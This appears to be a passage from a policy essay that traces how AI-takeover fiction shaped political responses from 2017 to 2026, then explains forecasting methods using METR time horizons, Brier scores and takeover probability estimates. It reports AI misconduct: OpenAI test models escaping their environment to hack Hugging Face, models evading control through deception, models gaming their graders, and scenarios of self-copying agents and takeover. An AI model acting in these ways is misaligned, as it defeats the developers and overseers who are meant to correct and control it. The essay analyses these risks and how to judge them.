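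One clause of the order does describe a danger like the Entity. The order required developers to report on very powerful models, and it listed three dangers such models might pose: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Researchers were already testing for this kind of evasion before the film came out. The Taskrabbit experiment on GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023, was part of such a test. The clause would very likely have been included even if Biden had not seen the film.

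### A film made for diplomats

*Slaughterbots* differs from these films because its makers wanted to change policy. Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released the short film in November 2017, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. In the film, swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill students and politicians. Russell then appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist.

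The drones in the film kill exactly the people someone has told them to kill, and never develop a will of their own or try to take over. The film therefore gave diplomats a more accurate picture of autonomous weapons than *The Terminator* does, at least of what they look like and why they kill. The realism of its scenario is more debatable. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, objected that the film ignored the defences people would build against small drones. Russell and his colleagues replied that defences might not arrive in time or protect everyone.

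The influence of *Slaughterbots* on governments is hard to show. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the Pentagon's policy on them dates from 2012, so neither began with the film. It gave campaigners a comparison that anyone could understand in a few minutes. To show that it did more, a historian would need records of a delegation changing its position after the screening and citing the film as a reason.

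### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opened with a film reference, "When will Skynet be fully operational?" The following week Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Vance said he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. He didn't name it, but it was almost certainly *AI 2027*.

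Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This is similar to the dilemma in the scenario, where OpenBrain's race with DeepCent makes everyone reluctant to slow down. But American officials had been talking about an AI race with China for years, so Vance could have got the idea from somewhere other than Kokotajlo.

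The interview shows that a forecast written as a story reached the second-highest official in the country within seven weeks, but not that the story changed a decision. The race with China is a much better example of a sociotechnical imaginary than the takeover, because only the race is backed by money and official policy.

### Trump and the marching robots

President Trump has used the story of an AI takeover to dismiss warnings about AI. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that "AI taking over the World" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he described the hoax as the belief that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The same day he phoned a technology conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster*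 (Basu, 2026) adds that Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The warnings Trump was answering did not involve marching robots. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and an attack that July in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and worked together to hack Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

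The July attack is evidence, while the 6 to 12 months is Amodei's guess, which someone could reasonably reject. President Trump instead rejected an image of the danger from films. This is the mistake about AI's form that Cave and colleagues worried about in 2019. If he sincerely thinks the danger consists of humanoid robots, he can feel reassured because he sees none.

Trump also asked why business leaders would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". One possible answer is that they believe what they say.

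Eight days later, Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that American documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, notes that "superintelligence" already meant intelligence beyond human abilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that concept. He had been running polls on new names while people protested against data centres. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the label as part of an effort to improve AI's image.

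The executive order that followed gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes it: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition includes email filters. The order applies only to the executive branch's own documents and does not change statutes, so its direct legal effect is small, but it could still cause real confusion. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably using the word in a narrower sense than the order does.

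The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, got its name from this rebranding, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is a task force of officials who coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. The name sounds like something from a comic book, and "Force" may echo the Space Force, which Trump founded in his first term, but nothing shows that he took either part of the name from fiction.

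Trump then softened his tone, but not consistently. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said the dangers were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Eleven days later he warned other leaders against robust regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). On 4 December he said AI "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful.

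His administration's measures have been steadier than his remarks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in June, three months before the posts about a hoax, Trump signed an order requesting a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had requested 90 days. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems against attack. In late September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). As in 1984, hacking was a specific problem the government could act on. The takeover story affected how the president talked about AI, but there is no sign that it influenced the order.

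### Warnings from Beijing and London

Other governments have taken the idea of losing control more seriously. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

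These warnings closely resemble the takeover story, but they rest on claims that people can investigate. *Qiushi*'s claim about existing models fits the attack on Hugging Face. Its claim about an intelligence explosion is Good's argument from 1965, and evidence that models sometimes get around their constraints does little to establish it. Burnham's tipping point is a forecast about AI research, so OpenAI's record of its agents' research work is relevant, but people still chose the tasks and assigned them to the agents.

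Governments can also have strategic reasons for what they say. RTL Today reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out two American models for their hacking abilities and warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. China is behind the American companies and would gain if everyone slowed down, which is a reason to check *Qiushi*'s claims independently. Outsiders can do this by testing the models.

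As a remedy, Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. This has little in common with science fiction, since governments already use inspectors and incident reports to regulate aircraft and medicines.

### What California's law requires

If lawmakers had taken the content of a rule from the takeover story, that rule should appear in the laws written for the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who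 report catastrophic risks.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
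- evades the control of its developer or user.

HAL would meet the last description and part of the one before it, although his ship's crew is too small to reach 50 deaths. But nothing in SB 53 depends on whether a model is conscious, hates people, wants freedom or has a body. If a system like OpenAI's boat-racing agent were far more capable and had access to real equipment, it could meet the definition while pursuing only a high score.

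An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, as the astronaut does with HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A rule like this can match a film because the film-maker and the engineer both thought of the same obvious precaution. Factories, for example, have emergency stop buttons on their presses and conveyor belts, and no one attributes those to the film.

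The wording of SB 53 suggests that its ideas came from AI research more than from fiction. Developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawmakers needed this exception because researchers regularly test whether models will deceive them. Without it, developers could have had to tell the state about every test that provoked deception.

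## How to tell a justified forecast from a story

A minister may receive one forecast that AI will take over within three years and another that progress is about to stall. Both may come with a chart and a plausible story, so how convincing they feel is a poor guide to whether they are justified. The minister's staff can put both through the same six steps: write the claim down with a date, name the mechanism, find a reference class, test rival curves on data not used to fit them, vary the uncertain inputs, and publish probabilities and score them. A forecast that fails a step may still come true, but readers have less reason to expect it to.

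### Write the claim down with a date

A checkable claim names a measure, a threshold, a deadline and somebody who will decide whether it came true. An example is "By the end of 2027, METR will publish a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 167 hours for a public model." The claim "AGI is near" specifies none of these, so the forecaster can decide afterwards what it meant.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Two people who bet in 2020 on whether AGI would arrive by 2026 could both now claim to have won.

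The claim also has to allow for the measure no longer tracking progress. METR's old task set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Scores on a test with so few unsolved tasks will soon plateau whether or not AI has stopped improving. Anyone who forecasts a stall should say in advance how the forecast would change if METR changes its tasks.

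### Name the mechanism

A trend line shows that something has grown, but a forecaster needs to know why it grew to say what would stop it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. The reasoning is probably that developers will run out of computing to reallocate. A developer that uses 2 per cent of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying many chips. One that uses 50 per cent can only double the amount before it has to increase its total computing.

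This is a good mechanism because people can check it before the trend changes by finding out how developers divide their computing power. In November 2026 horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared, but the forecast has another year to run. "The machine wakes up" is not a mechanism in this sense, since nobody can say what to measure beforehand.

### Multiply the steps

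Many forecasts are chains of events. By the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The probability of a longer chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance, so it will probably fail even though every step sounds likely.

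People often judge a forecast more likely when it includes more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional forecasters in the summer of 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. The second average should not have been higher, because every future with both events also includes the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to imagine the suspension, which made the less likely forecast seem more likely.

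Multiplication can mislead too, usually by making the answer too low. Multiplying five 80 per cent chances gives 33 per cent, which is correct only if each 80 per cent is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone instead judges the steps separately, and all five depend on whether AI research keeps speeding up. There is a 75 per cent chance that it does, in which case each step is 95 per cent likely. If it doesn't, each is 35 per cent likely. Each step is still 80 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all five happen is 58 per cent.

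Other plots may lead to the same outcome. If one plot has a 33 per cent chance and two others have 20 per cent each, and all three are independent, the outcome has a 57 per cent chance. Refuting the first plot therefore does not rule out the outcome.

Doubting one stage of a forecast can also be a reason to believe another, so a sceptic who gives each stage a low probability and multiplies them may go wrong. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides a possible intelligence explosion into a loop of three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI labour caused this has to conclude that a given amount of effort now produces more progress, which strengthens the case for the third stage.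 He still thinks an explosion is far from inevitable, mainly because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments.

Scenarios can still be useful. A writer who has to explain how an AI on a company's servers gets money may find a step that nobody monitors, which banks could then start monitoring. Similarly, a fire drill that imagines a fire on one particular staircase is useful even though a real fire will probably start somewhere else. *AI 2027* also contained enough figures for its authors to grade it a year later.

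### Find a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. Those outcomes are useful because the forecaster did not invent them to fit a story. For example, someone who thinks a new kitchen will take six weeks should first find out how long the neighbours' kitchens took.

The State of AI Report's record is a reasonable reference class for one-year predictions about the AI industry. Forty-eight per cent of its 69 predictions came true in time, so a forecaster can start a new prediction of the same kind at about even odds, then adjust for whatever is special about the case. Somebody found each of those predictions interesting enough to publish, so the 48 per cent doesn't apply to a dull claim, such as that OpenAI will release another model next year.

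The class of past cases a forecaster chooses can decide the answer. A forecaster can pick solar power to argue that AI progress will continue, or iPod storage to argue that it will stop. It is more honest to use several classes and report the whole range of results. If the results differ widely, past cases are weak evidence, and the forecast has to rest mostly on the mechanism.

### Test rival curves on later data

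For its original paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either. But a good fit to old data is a weak test, because a curve with more adjustable numbers can match random variation in the data. The University of Pennsylvania's S-curve closely fitted the 15 models it was based on, then failed to predict the next ones.

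Forecasters can compare two curves by fitting them to all but the latest results and checking which comes closer to the results left out. For example, in METR's January 2026 update, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has one of 60 minutes. Both curves pass through those two points and predict the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

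| Curve | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 hour 22 minutes | 3.9 times too low |
| Exponential | 3 hours | 1.8 times too low |

METR's estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The exponential forecast falls just inside the interval, and the straight-line forecast falls far below it. Both were too low, which suggests that growth was speeding up. Two points are the minimum for this kind of test, so a serious one would use every model and repeat it with several cut-off dates.

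Fithian held back families of tasks when fitting a curve, which tests whether the curve also describes unfamiliar tasks. To test whether a curve predicts the future, a forecaster needs to hold back the most recent models. If the models are chosen at random, the curve only has to fill gaps between neighbours, which is much easier.

### Vary the uncertain inputs

In a sensitivity test, forecasters change the inputs and record how much the forecast changes. If changing an input hardly affects the forecast, people can stop arguing about that input.

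In spring 2026, a forecaster predicting when AI would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, could have started from 16 hours in March, the most that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. AI would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if each took seven.

There is now a newer starting point. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. METR dates models by their release, which was 3 September. Only 2.1 doublings remain, so AI reaches 167 hours in April 2027 at the faster rate and in November 2027 at the slower one. The fast forecast has barely moved, while the slow one has come forward by more than three months. Between March and September, then, progress was closer to the fast rate. (Counting from November,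 when METR published the result, would put the fast forecast in the summer of 2027.)

The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives another doubling time, 4.8 months, from a different set of machine learning tasks for which a language model estimated the human hours. The table combines these figures.

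| Horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.8 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | August 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours | April 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 92 hours | December 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 |

The corners are less likely than the middle because they need both inputs to be extreme. Even so, reasonable inputs can move the date by more than a year and a half, and someone who announces "April 2027" hides this. The two inputs matter about equally. At the fast rate, changing the start moves the date by about eight and a half months. With a start of 40 hours, changing the doubling time moves it by seven months.

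Asking about real jobs instead of benchmark tasks changes the forecast more than either. At OpenAI, the horizon for real jobs seems to be 15 to 20 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, a gap of about four doublings. If that gap stays constant, AI would reach a month-long horizon on such jobs in the summer of 2028 at the fast rate, or in the first half of 2030 at the slow one.

AI might also do month-long projects sooner because, as Cotra points out, long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour bug fix, but they can share a month of work on a shopping website. Teams of agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much bigger projects. She suspects this won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

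### Publish probabilities and score them

"Likely" can mean 55 per cent or 95, so a forecaster who uses only words can rarely be caught out. With a number, anyone can work out a Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. One takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up both possible outcomes and gives twice these figures.)

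| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Someone who always says 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The 90 per cent forecaster does very well when right and terribly when wrong, so it doesn't pay to exaggerate. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent. A forecaster who says 60 can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while one who says 90 can expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, if the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

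*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because the first part does not depend on the forecast and the second part is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

A single result proves little about which forecaster is better. If every event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90 per cent will still score worse than one who says 60 per cent on one question in ten, on average. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its typical random variation after about 16 unrelated questions.

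Forecasts of a quantity need a range. Cotra's January forecast of the year's longest time horizon, for example, ran from about 15 hours at the 20th percentile to about 40 at the 80th. If her forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 per cent of results should fall between her 20th and 80th percentiles. A forecaster whose results nearly always fall outside that range is overconfident, however good the reasoning sounds.

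### Extrapolation or first principles

Extrapolating a trend requires existing data. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do at all, he prefers to reason from first principles, considering how hard a task is and what computing, data and training it would take.

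As evidence, he cites people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of present AI. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where programmers could write down explicit rules, but deep learning then succeeded without such rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming, mathematics and image generation.

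Erdil mainly criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output in ten years. In rough terms, Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect 20 per cent of work and that automation would pay for itself in 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Costs there would fall by 15 per cent, which raises productivity by 17.6 per cent, and 4.6 per cent of 17.6 per cent is 0.8 per cent. Erdil does not dispute this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but he objects that Acemoglu keeps the 20 per cent fixed for a decade in which AI will learn new tasks.

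Erdil's own estimate starts from the brain, which he says performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. AI developers already have that much computing, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations, a ceiling that Erdil derives from thermodynamics. He estimates that the computing used for AI so far is between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, that growth covers three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20 per cent chance of success. He halves this because the model may be wrong, and gets a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the real figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for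 a worse algorithm with more computing.

The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the upper limit. Starting from 10^26 instead of 10^30 lowers the chance only to 16 per cent, but lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^36 raises it to 50 per cent. The 10^45 figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of what the search needs, and nobody has a way of measuring the true limit. The calculation is therefore better evidence that human-level AI by 2030 was not absurd than of how likely it was.

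One of Erdil's predictions has held up well. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than economists thought, because evolution has had far longer to make people good at seeing and moving than at science. AI has since proved major theorems such as VP ≠ VNP, while household robots still work poorly. But AI's mathematics scores were already rising steeply when he wrote, so the prediction's success is not clear evidence for forecasting from first principles.

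Forecasts for the next year or two should rely mostly on extrapolation if AI sometimes completes the task, as it now does with month-long software tasks. When AI always fails at a task, as it probably does at running a company for a year without human help, its scores form a flat line at zero, and extending that line would imply that AI will never learn the task. Forecasts for such tasks, and any forecasts a decade ahead, should rely more on first principles and give a wide range around the answer.

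### A takeover and a stall

Paul Christiano forecasts roughly even odds of an AI takeover by November 2029 if developers go as fast as possible. The forecast has a date and a definition, but no obvious person or group to judge whether it came true. If developers slow down, the forecast no longer applies, and critics couldn't count the absence of a takeover by that date against it.

The mechanism in Christiano's forecast is that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and people can already observe models gaming their graders. A takeover by this route would require at least four steps. AI has to become capable enough in time, its goals have to conflict with people's, tests have to miss the conflict, and people have to fail to stop it. For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, each step needs a probability of about 84 per cent. A reader who disagrees with Christiano can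 say which step should have a lower probability.

The capability step has the newest evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz concludes something similar and adds that METR observed no bottlenecks. But the evidence of acceleration covers about a year at one company, and the new pace could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. When growth compounds, small changes to such a number can move the forecast date by years, as they did in the model behind *AI 2027*. Both writers either state the condition that the acceleration compounds or list ways it could fail. The evidence is strong enough to take the capability step seriously, but the extrapolation alone does not justify giving it a probability of 84 per cent.

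Christiano also put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1. If it is 10 per cent and both figures assume no slowdown, the risk would have to be about a quarter in each of the following two years for the total to reach even odds. Expecting such a steep rise is coherent, but it makes the forecast slow to test. Someone who starts out giving equal odds to Christiano and to a sceptic who sees almost no risk should still give Christiano 47 per cent after a year without a takeover.

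The forecast that progress will stall needs the same treatment, starting with a definition of a stall. One version is that no model released by 1 December 2027 will have a time horizon above 80 hours on METR's newest tasks, which allows for one doubling from September 2026. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, the horizon would still reach about 177 hours by then, so the threshold separates a stall from a slowdown.

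A stall in progress also requires several things to happen together, though people often treat it as the default. The gains from reinforcement learning have to run out, new methods have to fail to replace them, and AI's help with research has to be too small to make up the difference. If we give each condition an 80 per cent chance and multiply, the chance of a stall is 51 per cent. The reference class gives a lower figure. If the current fast trend is three years old, Lindy's law gives a 29 per cent chance that it will change within 15 months, and that includes the chance that it speeds up.

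The plateau forecasts tested on later models have done badly so far. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October is better evidence for a plateau, but it concerns real jobs at 80 per cent reliability, so it supports a different claim. Someone could be right that AI will disappoint employers in 2027 but wrong that it will stop improving on METR's tasks. On present evidence, the stall as defined here looks unlikely by the deadline. Christiano's number is harder to judge because there is no trend to extend for the steps after capability.

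### Events with no precedent

No AI has ever taken over, so no reference class fits a takeover well. One standard method for events that have never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives a chance of 3/(*n* + 4) that it will happen in the next three years. Counting the 70 years since AI research got its name in 1956 gives 4 per cent. Counting only the three years since developers began giving language models tools and internet access gives 43 per cent. Neither figure is much use to a minister, because the first includes decades in which no machine could have taken over anything, and the second would apply equally to any imagined catastrophe from any three-year-old technology.

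Scoring is also unreliable for forecasts of an AI takeover. Someone who gives a takeover a 50 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance scores almost 0, which is perfect, if there is no takeover, and 0.98 if there is one. Since there may be nobody left to compare the scores after a takeover, the sceptic will look better in nearly every future in which people can compare them.

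Forecasters can score predictions about events that might lead to an AI takeover, such as whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there for a week against its developer's wishes. If people who fear a takeover do better on twenty such questions than people who don't, they deserve more trust about the next twenty. But that record wouldn't justify trusting them about the takeover itself, which might depend on something that none of the questions covered.

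Warnings can also change what they predict. If governments act on a forecast and the disaster doesn't come, the forecast may have been wrong, or their action may have prevented the disaster. Stating beforehand that the forecast depends on whether developers slow down, as Christiano did, helps only if people can later agree on whether they did.

A government can sometimes act without a precise estimate of a risk. If honest estimates run from 1 to 40 per cent, it can first look for measures that would be worth their cost even if the risk were only 1 per cent. Requiring developers to report serious incidents probably passes that test. Halting all training of larger models would cost far more, so the case for it depends much more on how high the risk is.
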